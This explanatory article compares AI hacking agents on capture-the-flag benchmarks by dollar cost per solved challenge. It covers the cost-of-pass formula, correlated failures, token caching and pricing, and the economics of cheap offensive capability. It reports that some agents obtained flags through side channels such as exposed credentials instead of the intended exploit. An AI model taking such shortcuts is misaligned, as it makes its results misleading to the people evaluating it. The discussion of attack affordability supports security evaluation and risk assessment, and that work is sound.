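# Dollar cost per solved challenge as a way to compare AI hacking agents

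## Why count dollars as well as solved challenges

Cost per solve is a measure for comparing AI agents that attempt security puzzles. It is the total amount spent on running an agent's language model, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successful attempts. Researchers and companies usually rank these agents by solve rate, the share of puzzles (or of attempts) solved. Since 2024, a growing number of them have wanted the dollar figure reported too. The difference between an agent that solves a puzzle for fifty cents and one that solves it for fifty dollars matters to a company choosing a testing tool, and to anyone worried about who else might use it.

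### Puzzles, agents and tokens

The puzzles come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which security students and professionals compete for points. A CTF challenge gives the player some deliberately flawed software, such as a small website or a badly encrypted file. The player finds the flaw and exploits it to reach a secret string, the flag, which proves that the attack worked. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 challenges from four competitions into a public test that AI laboratories still run. Its subjects include cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from the finished product). *Cybench* measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

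An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools such as a command line, together with the software around it, called the harness. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model reads the task and its memory of recent steps, then writes a response containing one command. The harness executes the command on an isolated Linux machine and adds the output to the memory, and the model reads again. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of permitted rounds. A program then compares the answer with the flag and awards 1 or 0. One complete run is called an attempt. CTFs are convenient to score because nobody has to judge the quality of the work, but this also makes it easy to raise the score by paying for more attempts.

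Every round of the loop costs money. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, and they normally charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the standard formula for the cost, which is tokens read times the reading price plus tokens written times the writing price. At invented prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, an attempt that reads 1.5 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $3 plus $1, or $4. Reading adds more to the bill than a newcomer might expect, because the harness sends the memory back at each round and the provider charges for much of the same text again.

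Reasoning models add to output costs because their developers train them to write out a long chain of working before they answer or act, and providers bill that working as output. The working helps on hard problems, where the model can try an approach, notice the failure and start over, but its length varies enormously between models. Splunk's *Measure AI by Cost-Per-Outcome*, a vendor's blog post, cites a result from OckBench research in which two models reached the same accuracy, one with roughly 1,600 tokens and the other with 42,000.

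### What the percentage leaves out

Suppose two agents each try 100 challenges once and solve 80 of them. The first spends $40 in total and the second spends $2,000. Both have a solve rate of 80%, but the first costs 50 cents per solved challenge and the second costs $25.

A fifty-fold difference in cost can occur in practice. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran several published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple baselines. One baseline, called warming, asked the same model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, and slightly increased the randomness on each try. The best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than warming. One of the elaborate agents, LATS, cost over fifty times as much as warming. The papers that introduced these agents had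 not given running cost as a headline figure.

Kapoor and colleagues argued that evaluators must control for cost even if they don't care about saving money, because retrying raises accuracy whenever answers are easy to check, and evaluators learn nothing about agent design from that gain. They cite AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to zero on the first try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

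A CTF challenge is very easy to check because the flag is either right or wrong. *Cost per Flag* (pwnkit, 2026), from the maker of an automated security tester, reports that the tool solved 93 of 95 challenges (97.9%) using GPT-5.4, at $0.48 per attempt and $5.20 per flag. Those prices imply about eleven attempts for each flag, which few readers would guess from the solve rate alone.

Agents also solve more challenges when they are allowed longer attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests models for the big AI laboratories, gave agents far larger token budgets than evaluators normally do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the solve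 rate, so each additional gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before. Solve rates measured at different budgets are therefore hardly comparable, and a solve rate published without its budget is difficult to interpret.

The choice of model also affects the cost. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar tested a range of models on 54 purpose-built vulnerable websites and found that the most expensive way of doing the work cost roughly a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared alongside closed ones throughout the price range. The strongest single model, Kimi K3, solved 45 of the 54 for $24.09 in total.

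Koyalwar gives another reason to distrust solve rates, and counting dollars does not fix it. In the runs audited for the paper, about a quarter of the agents got the flag through a side channel, such as an exposed credential, instead of the intended route. A flag obtained that way still counts as a solve, and quite possibly a cheap one.

### The case for a dollar figure

The most direct reason to count dollars is that they show who can afford the capability. Even at a 5% success rate, an agent that costs $2 an attempt produces a success for about $40, and an attacker who can retry without penalty against many targets has little reason to mind the failures. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes this argument and proposes reporting "Expected Cost per Success" alongside the usual percentage. Defenders have long relied on what Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls attacker scarcity, the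 assumption that sophisticated attacks need rare experts and a lot of their time. Testing that assumption requires knowing what a successful attack costs, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

In an earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, people with chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to spend almost never solved the harder CTF challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available agent, running on two Anthropic models. It solved every one in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The score shows that the agent can do these tasks, and at that price almost anyone can pay for them. Nobody was defending the target systems, so the figure doesn't include the cost of getting past defenders.

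Dollar costs can also be compared with wages. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) introduced *cost-of-pass*, a general measure for language models that compares the expected cost of one correct answer with the cost of a human expert. A solve rate such as 76% can't be compared with a consultant's invoice in this way.

The case for counting dollars grew stronger in 2026 because of saturation, which happens when scores on a test get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the agents. In 2024, the best agents that Zhang and colleagues tried could solve, without hints, only challenges that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was able to run, in every one of ten trials, and judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. Agents that all score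 100% can still differ in how much they cost to run. Cost can also distinguish agents that score well below the maximum. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that two models both scored 76% on Cybench, but one cost about three times as much per solve.

### Sixteen teams level at the top

Scores in human contests hit the same ceiling. BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, ran a 48-hour CTF in March 2026 with mostly easy to medium challenges. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists 688 teams in the final table. The first sixteen tied at 6,244 points, and the seventeenth had 6,065.

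Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) includes an account of the event by a competitor from a security consultancy. All sixteen teams had solved every challenge. A year earlier only the winning team had come close, and the challenges had not become much easier. According to the competitor, the top ten teams had automated the whole process, with software that watched the contest site, set several agents on each new challenge and submitted flags as soon as they appeared. The competitor used a $100-a-month subscription whose weekly token allowance just covered the contest. This setup solved almost every challenge but came nowhere near winning, because speed broke the ties. The competitor concluded that beating the other teams took more agents, better agents and faster processors, and therefore more money.

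The solve count still ranked the seventeenth team against the fortieth, but it could not rank the first sixteen, which were tied. The tie-break measured speed rather than spending. The winners ran several models in parallel, with another model passing discoveries between them, which saved time but used tokens that a slower team would not have needed. The fastest team may well have had one of the worst costs per solve among the sixteen, but the scoreboard doesn't record spending, so there is no way to tell.

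Solve counts were still informative at some events. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that a human-only team solved all 36 challenges at Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Include Security found in 2026 that agents could not solve most challenges at harder events such as DEF CON without human help.

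Another remedy for saturation is to set harder tests. According to Epoch AI, a research group, early comparisons of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on nearly saturated benchmarks and so missed a large difference in the ability to develop exploits. Reporting costs on those same benchmarks might not have revealed it, because an agent that solves easy puzzles cheaply may still be unable to solve hard ones. The newer suite in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which uses real software and hardware, is far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges in its "Hard" tier, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the tier above.

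### The objection from peak capability

People who assess danger have a serious case against focusing on price. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release wants to know whether it can carry out a damaging attack. If it can, and a hostile state would pay $10,000 for the result, it hardly matters that another model solves challenges for less. Average cost can also mislead, because an agent that solved only the two-minute challenges and quickly gave up on the rest could have an excellent cost per solve.

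Evaluators who limit spending can also miss a capability entirely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must attack in many linked steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, and no model that AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tend to be the ones a risk assessor cares about. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens, could finish tasks that take a human around 40 minutes four times out of five. With 50 million tokens, it could finish tasks of around 4 hours at the same success rate.

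Kapoor and colleagues advised against using dollar costs to compare models scientifically, because prices fall over time and a large provider may charge less for reasons unrelated to its model. They wanted dollar costs used for what they called downstream evaluation, where someone is deciding what to buy and the price itself matters.

The objection holds against ranking agents by cost alone. It is much weaker against reporting cost beside the solve rate, because "possible at all" always means possible at some budget. In AISI's own search for the ceiling, attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a hobbyist could afford the capability that smaller budgets had concealed. AISI adds that as tokens get cheaper, others will be able to afford feats that only a rich actor can afford today. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, calls for risk assessments that account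 for the computing power an adversary could add.

The sensible compromise is to plot capability against the amount of computing used during the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends reporting results this way. A risk assessor can look at the highest capability on the curve, and a buyer can look at the part that fits the budget.

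### From a paragraph to a proposal

In 2024, cost was a secondary concern in research on hacking agents. Some papers included a paragraph comparing the estimated cost of a successful attack with that of a human's time. Zhang and colleagues recorded tokens and running time but reported the share of challenges solved as their main result. That July, Kapoor and colleagues argued for measuring cost as well as success in agents of every kind. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for testing changes to coding agents, still cites them and reports a cost with every score.

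The security literature began to take up dollar costs in 2025. That February, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) called for economic metrics, and *D-CIPHER* (2025), which describes a team of cooperating CTF agents, reported dollar costs alongside its solve rates. Irregular's proposal followed, and AISI endorsed it in March 2026 as a useful gauge of whether an attack is economically feasible. In July, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that public benchmarks were "totally saturated" and that their successors should measure the effort or cost of a long attack. Soon after, Kassianik and colleagues published their comparison at fixed cost levels and called tests of peak capability useful but incomplete.

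These proposals measure dollars per solved challenge but differ in which costs they count. *D-CIPHER* gives the average cost of the challenges its agents solved, which, as worded, excludes spending on failures. Irregular divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With pwnkit's figures, the first method would give roughly $0.48 if successful and failed attempts cost about the same, while the second gives $5.20.

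## The expected cost of one success

Irregular's method estimates the expected cost of running an agent on a challenge until it succeeds once. *Cost-of-Pass*, an April 2025 paper by Erol, El, Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford, set out the general form of this method. It adapted the idea from the economics of production, where Michael Farrell proposed in 1957 to judge producers by the lowest cost at which they could make a given output. A language model is an unreliable producer because it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

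### Retrying until an attempt succeeds

For one model and one problem, let C be the average cost of an attempt and R the probability that an attempt succeeds. Assume that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success.

Call the expected number of attempts N. The buyer always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − R it fails, which puts the buyer back at the start with N more attempts to expect. So N = 1 + (1 − R)N, and solving for N gives 1/R. An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average. Multiplying by the cost of an attempt gives the cost-of-pass:

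v = C / R

Halving the cost of an attempt lowers the expected cost of one success, v, exactly as much as doubling the success rate, R. If the model never succeeds, R is zero and v is infinite.

Failures often cost more than successes, because an agent that finds the flaw stops, while one that doesn't may continue until it reaches its budget cap. The formula still holds because C is an average over both. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) gives a version for energy instead of dollars that separates the two. The expected energy per success is the energy used by a successful attempt plus (1 − R)/R times the energy used by a failed one, where (1 − R)/R is the average number of failures before the first success.

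Failed attempts can account for most of the cost of a success. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5 on 104 deliberately vulnerable websites. It solved 67.3% of them per pass, at an average of 15 cents for a successful attempt and 50.5 cents for a failed one. On average, each solve therefore cost roughly 40 cents, made up of 15 cents for the successful attempt and about 24.5 cents for earlier failures.

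### The average bill and a sufficient budget

For example, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported C = $3.52 and R = 0.40 for a GPT-4 agent attacking known flaws in real software. With those figures, one success takes an expected 2.5 attempts and has an expected cost of $8.80.

A budget of exactly $8.80 covers only two attempts, and both fail 36% of the time. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ, because (1 − R)ⁿ is the chance that all n fail.

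| Attempts allowed | Budget needed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.52 | 40% |
| 2 | $7.04 | 64% |
| 3 | $10.56 | 78% |
| 4 | $14.08 | 87% |
| 5 | $17.60 | 92% |
| 6 | $21.12 | 95% |
| 10 | $35.20 | 99% |

A 95% chance of success requires a budget of $21.12 for six attempts, which is 2.4 times the expected cost. A buyer who stops at the first success usually leaves much of that budget unspent. The average spend is $8.39, including the cases where all six attempts fail.

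A buyer who wants many successes can plan around the mean, because good and bad luck largely even out. For a hundred successes, the expected bill is $880, and a little under $1,000 would be enough about 95% of the time. A buyer who needs to get into one particular system can't rely on this averaging, and so has more reason to plan around the larger figure.

Two agents with the same cost-of-pass can therefore carry different risks of overspending. An agent that costs $8.80 per attempt and always succeeds has the same cost-of-pass as one that costs 88 cents per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, but the second agent needs 29 attempts, or $25.52, for a 95% chance of at least one success. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure uses only averages, and suggest adding a measure of variance or reporting a median or worst case.

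### The cheapest option, humans included

A buyer choosing among several models cares about the cheapest. Erol and colleagues define the frontier cost-of-pass of a problem as the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert. The expert's cost is the hours worked multiplied by an hourly rate. The gain from a new model is how much it lowers that minimum.

Suppose a human would charge $25 for a problem and the best existing model has a cost-of-pass of $8.80, so the frontier is $8.80. A new model at $6 brings a gain of $2.80. A new model at $12 brings no gain, even if it succeeds more often than any other model, because nobody trying to minimise the expected cost of that problem would choose it. The gain also depends on what was already on the market, so the same model might have brought a much larger gain if it had been released a month earlier.

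### Averaging over several challenges

The cost per solve across a benchmark depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after dividing cost by success rate. If two challenges each cost $1 per attempt and have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, attempting each once costs $2 and yields one solve on average. Dividing total cost by expected solves therefore gives $2.00 per solve. Calculating the cost-of-pass for each challenge separately gives $1.11 and $10.00, which average $5.56.

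Each figure is right for a different buyer. The $2.00 average suits an attacker who will take any weak system out of thousands, since nine in ten solves come from the easy challenge. A company that needs an answer for every one of its systems has to keep paying until the hard one is solved, so its average cost is $5.56 per system.

If the harder challenge is impossible for the agent, the pooled figure rises only to $2.22, while the mean of the separate figures becomes infinite. *Efficient Agents* (2025), from the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO, includes a real case of this. The small open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B cost 13 cents per correct answer overall on a test for general assistants, the lowest of six models. It solved nothing on the hardest of the test's three levels, so its cost per correct answer there was infinite. The paper calls the 13 cents cost-of-pass, but it is average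 cost divided by average accuracy. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check the calculation as well as the name.

Erol and colleagues replace any cost-of-pass above the human's price with that price before averaging the separate figures, which keeps them all finite. If the human's price is $25, the average for the pair with one impossible challenge is $13.06.

This makes the human's price a penalty for failure, and on hard problems the penalty can be far larger than all the other costs. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the human's price was set at $20 a problem. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came out at $15.33 per problem, though each of its attempts cost about a fiftieth of a cent. Nearly all of the $15.33 is the human's fee for the problems the model never solved, which works out to 23 out of 30.

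The fallback assumes that a qualified human always succeeds, which is doubtful for very hard problems. It also assumes the buyer knows in advance which problems the model can't solve and sends them straight to the human, so the model's failed attempts on them are never counted. Those attempts cost next to nothing in a mathematics test, but an agent that costs $3.52 an attempt could become noticeably expensive before anyone stopped it. When Erol and colleagues replaced American hourly rates for the human with Indian ones, the comparison shifted slightly towards small, error-prone models, because paying a human to handle their failures had become cheaper.

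### When attempts fail for the same reason

The table of budgets assumes that every attempt on every target has a 40% chance of success. Fang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each of 15 targets, so under that assumption it should have succeeded on about 14, and it succeeded on 13. The difference is too small to prove anything, but the two failures probably had causes that another attempt would not have removed. The agent could not navigate one website's menus, which depended on scripts, and the other flaw was described in Chinese while the agent's instructions were in English. If those two targets were out of reach, no budget would have given the agent a 95% chance on a target picked at random from the set.

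Dhakal and colleagues provide a larger test, because they ran all 104 websites twice. Each pass solved 70. If every website had the same 67.3% chance of being solved on each pass, the second pass should have solved about 23 of the 34 that the first had missed, but it solved only 11. Even at the average price of 27 cents an attempt, retrying those 34 would have cost 82 cents for each new solve, about twice the pooled cost per solve.

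Part of the explanation is that challenges differ in difficulty. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own success probability R and calculates the chance of solving it within n attempts as 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor each time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over a benchmark can shrink much more slowly, because the easy problems get solved and the hard ones remain. If every challenge has a 50% success rate, five attempts leave about 3% unsolved. If half the challenges have a 90% rate and half have a 10% rate, the average is still 50%, but five attempts leave about 30% unsolved.

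*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for correlated attempts. If the outcomes of k attempts have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The two Codex passes have a correlation of about 0.52, so they are equivalent to 1.3 independent passes, which should solve 77% of the websites. They solved 78%. At the same correlation, six passes would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

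The effect also appears outside hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69% of the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) on the first attempt and 87% within eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded on more than 99.9% within eight. Changing models may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of linked programming requests. All ten failed the same 44 chains on the first attempt, but the expected number would be 0.2 if their failures were independent. On 19 of those chains, every model failed all eight attempts.

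Refusals are the clearest case of attempts failing from a shared cause. When Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. It therefore has no finite cost per solve, and its entry is blank because of its safety filters, which tells us nothing about its skill.

Attempts can also change the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) separates targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program file on the attacker's own machine, from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. Evaluators normally restart a CTF challenge from the same state for each attempt, which suits the formula. When the effects persist, a failed attempt may make the next one less likely to succeed, and C/R can badly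 understate the cost.

### Success rates from a handful of runs

R can't be observed directly, so Erol and colleagues estimated it from eight runs of each model on up to 128 problems per test. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight runs about two times in three. Its true cost-of-pass is 20 times the cost of an attempt, perhaps a few cents, but the evaluator records it as infinite and uses the full price of a human instead. One success in eight runs is hardly more informative. The usual 95% interval for R then runs from about 0.3% to 53%, which puts the cost-of-pass anywhere from roughly 2 to 300 times the cost of an attempt.

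Erol and colleagues simulated their sampling 10,000 times to get 95% intervals for their cost estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, they originally estimated $18.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the interval ran from $23.11 to $28.09, which doesn't include that estimate. This is likely because a simulated sample can easily miss a problem's only success, which raises that problem's cost from a fraction of a cent to $58, the price of a human solving it. The models' ranking barely changed, so it is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

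Pooled figures are steadier. The 40 cents per solve for Codex comes from 208 attempts and 140 successes, so one lucky or unlucky run would hardly change it. But it gives little information about any single website, and Dhakal and colleagues warn that two passes are too few to estimate the chance of success on individual tasks.

### Knowing when to stop

Retrying until success works only if the buyer can tell a success from a failure. Li and colleagues state this as a condition of their formula, which does not cover cases where someone accepts a wrong result as correct.

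Without that condition, cost-of-pass favors random guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its cost-of-pass is four times the cost of a very short answer. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to guess on GPQA-Diamond, and the result was about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. A buyer would get one right answer in four, on average, but couldn't tell which one was right. Erol and colleagues recommend excluding models that guess, shuffling the options and requiring consistent answers, or charging for failures.

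A flag avoids this difficulty because it is very hard to guess and the automatic check shows the agent's operator when to stop paying. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models and found 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning rather than in a tool's output. Reviewers attributed one to a guess and nine to memory. The models had worked out almost all the others. Dhakal and colleagues guarded against memorized flags by planting a new random flag for every run.

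Milner and colleagues, like Koyalwar, checked how agents got their flags. They could trace a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark. For a buyer who wants exploits and not merely flags, R must be multiplied by that share, which raises the cost of a success. A cost of $2.00 per flag becomes $2.30 to $3.23 per demonstrated exploit.

### Which models were cheapest in early 2025

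Erol and colleagues applied their method to ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, in three families. Lightweight models cost less than $1 per million tokens, large models were general-purpose systems such as GPT-4o, and reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the cheapest model on each of six tests, using the human's cost instead wherever the model cost more or never succeeded.

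| Test | Human price per problem | Cheapest model | Family | Cost per problem with human fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | Llama-3.1-8B | Lightweight | $0.00005 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | $3.50 | o3-mini | Reasoning | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions testing social bias) | $0.10 | GPT-4o | Large | $0.006 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | o1 | Reasoning | $8.07 |
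| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | o3-mini | Reasoning | $2.03 |

Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models were the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large models for questions that depend on knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. The last finding is the best supported. o1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, while Llama-3.1-8B cost 18 cents per million for both, yet o1 was far cheaper per solved AIME problem once the cost of failed attempts was included. Erol and colleagues also removed one family of models at a time and recalculated the frontier. Including the reasoning models lowered the cost of the AIME by 81%, while including either of the other two families lowered it by 0.2% or less.

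The results for knowledge are more mixed than the summary suggests, because large models did best on BBQ but two reasoning models led on GPQA-Diamond. Luck also affects the GPQA-Diamond results. Llama-3.1-8B answered 18% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.3-70B answered 46%, yet both came out at $18.58. With eight tries at a multiple-choice question, even a weak model will often be right once, and one cheap success is enough to avoid the $58 fee. A model can't guess a flag this way, so small models would have had a harder time on CTF challenges.

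None of the tasks involved security. The closest in form were 16 customer-service tasks in an appendix, where the models used tools over many rounds, as a hacking agent does. GPT-4o was the cheapest on these tasks at $1.22 each, compared with $2.06 for a human. The best lightweight and reasoning models cost at most seven cents more than GPT-4o.

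## What is counted as spending and what is left out

The C in the cost-of-pass formula is the average cost of an attempt. Evaluators usually calculate it from a log of tokens and a list of prices rather than taking it from an invoice, and they decide which expenses to include. Two evaluators can therefore report very different costs for the same attempt without either making a mistake.

### From a token log to a bill

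OpenAI charges one rate for tokens the model reads (input), another for tokens it writes (output), and a third, lower rate for cached input, which is text the model has recently read. Reasoning can make up most of the output. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where agents answer questions from scanned financial records, Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 34,400 output tokens per attempt, 24,300 of them for reasoning.

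Some logs are incomplete. *NatureBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on published scientific problems, lacked reliable output token counts for some models and estimated one token for every four characters the agent wrote. This estimate probably misses any reasoning that the log left out.

Cached input matters most for agents. If a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its stored work on the shared part and charge less for it. An agent's requests fit this pattern because each one resends the growing transcript. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storing text for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back at 0.025 to 0.1 times the normal price, depending on the model.

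A hypothetical agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and works for 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by a command. Over the attempt, the model reads 2.95 million tokens, but only 108,000 of them are new. The table uses the prices Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which match those OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists for GPT-6.2 Sol. Per million tokens, they are $2 for input, $10 for output, $2.50 to store text and $0.10 to read it back.

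| Type of text | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | 108,000 | $0.22 | $0.27 |
| Read again | 2,842,000 | $5.68 | $0.28 |
| Written by the model | 25,000 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | $6.15 | $0.80 |

Caching cuts this bill by 87%. The saving grows with the length of the attempt, because the agent rereads a longer transcript at every step. A 100-step attempt would cost $22.30 without caching and $2.09 with it. Failed attempts are often the longest, so an evaluator who ignores caching especially overstates their cost.

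*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saves on research agents that search the web. It compared normal caching with a baseline in which a random identifier at the start of the instructions made every request look new. The best caching method for each of four models cut costs by 41% to 80%. Those figures slightly overstate the saving, because the researchers stored the instructions in warm-up calls and recorded that cost separately.

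Programmers sometimes break caching by accident. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 caching defects that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In one agent, a live timestamp in the instructions changed the text on every call, so nothing after it could come from the cache. Another agent always recorded zero tokens stored in the cache, even though caching worked. Of the 120 defects, 108 produced no error message, so an evaluator could easily publish an inflated bill or a wrong token count without noticing.

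Slow commands can also raise the cost of an attempt. If the invented agent waited more than five minutes for a scan before its 40th step, Anthropic's short-term cache would expire and the provider would have to store the whole transcript again. This would add about 21 cents to an 80-cent attempt.

### Billed price or full price

Some evaluators leave out the discount for cached tokens on purpose. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, gives every model's cost at list price to make the models comparable. Providers had cached 68% of the input tokens, so the real bill was lower. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also reported full token prices for one coding agent, but it did so because its cost calculations did not yet account for cached tokens.

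Counting cached tokens at the discounted price instead of the full input price can reverse a ranking. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $1.56 per attempt and Gemini 4 Argon cost $2.45. At the full input price, the same tokens would have cost about $10.20 for Opus and $8.80 for Argon. Opus's list prices for input and output are both twice Argon's, but Opus read almost all of its input from the cache, while each Argon attempt included about 900,000 uncached tokens.

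A buyer needs the billed figure. The list-price figure is useful for comparisons that shouldn't depend on how well a harness works with a provider's cache. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific code, accommodates both by counting tokens in three ways, with text the model rereads counted in full, at a tenth, or not at all. The invented attempt above used 2.98 million, 417,000 or 133,000 tokens by these counts.

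### Which price, and for which model

Even the list price depends on the service the evaluator chooses. Claude Fable 5.2 normally costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic halves both prices for batches of requests that can wait, doubles them for its fast mode, and adds 10% for work done only in the United States. Batches are awkward for a hacking agent because it must see the result of each command before choosing the next.

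Long transcripts can trigger a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the usual input and cache rates for prompts over 272,000 tokens. The hypothetical agent would pass that length at its 133rd step. *TreasuryQA Bench* excludes such surcharges.

Prices per token are also hard to compare because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Since Claude 4.7, Anthropic's models have split text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier models did. If an old and a new model have the same price per token, reading the same file costs about 30% more with the new one.

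In security work, the model that answers may not be the one the customer requested. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications pass Fable 5.2 queries flagged by cybersecurity safeguards to the older Opus 4.8, but customers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. A cost figure labelled "Fable 5.2" could therefore combine the work and prices of two models.

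### Tools, machines and interruptions

Most published figures count only the cost of tokens. Kassianik and colleagues, for instance, treated the command line and Python as free on Cybench and excluded the cost of the machines. Leaving out such costs usually makes little difference. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches and 8 cents an hour for running an agent on its managed service. If the invented attempt took an hour and included ten searches, these charges would add 18 cents to the 80 cents for tokens.

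But there are exceptions. OpenAI charges $1.92 per 20 minutes for its largest container, the isolated computer on which an agent runs commands. An hour would cost $5.76, seven times the token bill. In a separate test of defensive investigations, Kassianik and colleagues did count paid tools, and one purchase of a domain's ownership history cost $1.29, more than twice what pwnkit reported for an entire attempt.

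Interruptions are harder to classify. Suppose the target machine crashes halfway through the hypothetical 80-cent attempt, after 25 steps, and the harness starts it again. The operator has paid 35 cents for the tokens used before the crash, but the agent did nothing wrong, so an evaluator who wants to measure the agent has a reason to exclude that amount. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) excludes runs with environment failures from the pass rate. Including the tools, the machine and the abandoned half raises the cost of the attempt from 80 cents to $1.33.

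Reported costs almost never include the cost of building the agent. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, they reported spending around $450 on model calls while developing DeepRed, a CTF benchmark that runs on full virtual machines, and put the cost of one sweep of ten models over ten challenges at around $70. Excluding development costs makes sense for an agent that someone will run thousands of times, but for a single test it can leave out most of the money spent.

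### Three ways to divide the bill

Evaluators commonly combine the costs of individual attempts in one of three ways. Some average the cost of successful attempts only. Others calculate cost per solve by dividing all spending by the number of solves. Others compare costs only on challenges that every agent solved, as the AI Security Institute has done with matched tasks.

Suppose two agents each try four challenges once:

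| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1 | Solved, $1.00 | Solved, $0.50 |
| Challenge 2 | Solved, $2.00 | Solved, $1.00 |
| Challenge 3 | Failed, $3.00 | Solved, $6.00 |
| Challenge 4 | Failed, $3.00 | Failed, $3.00 |
| Average cost of successful attempts | **$1.50** | $2.50 |
| All spending divided by solves | $4.50 | **$3.50** |
| Average cost on challenges both solved | $1.50 | **$0.75** |

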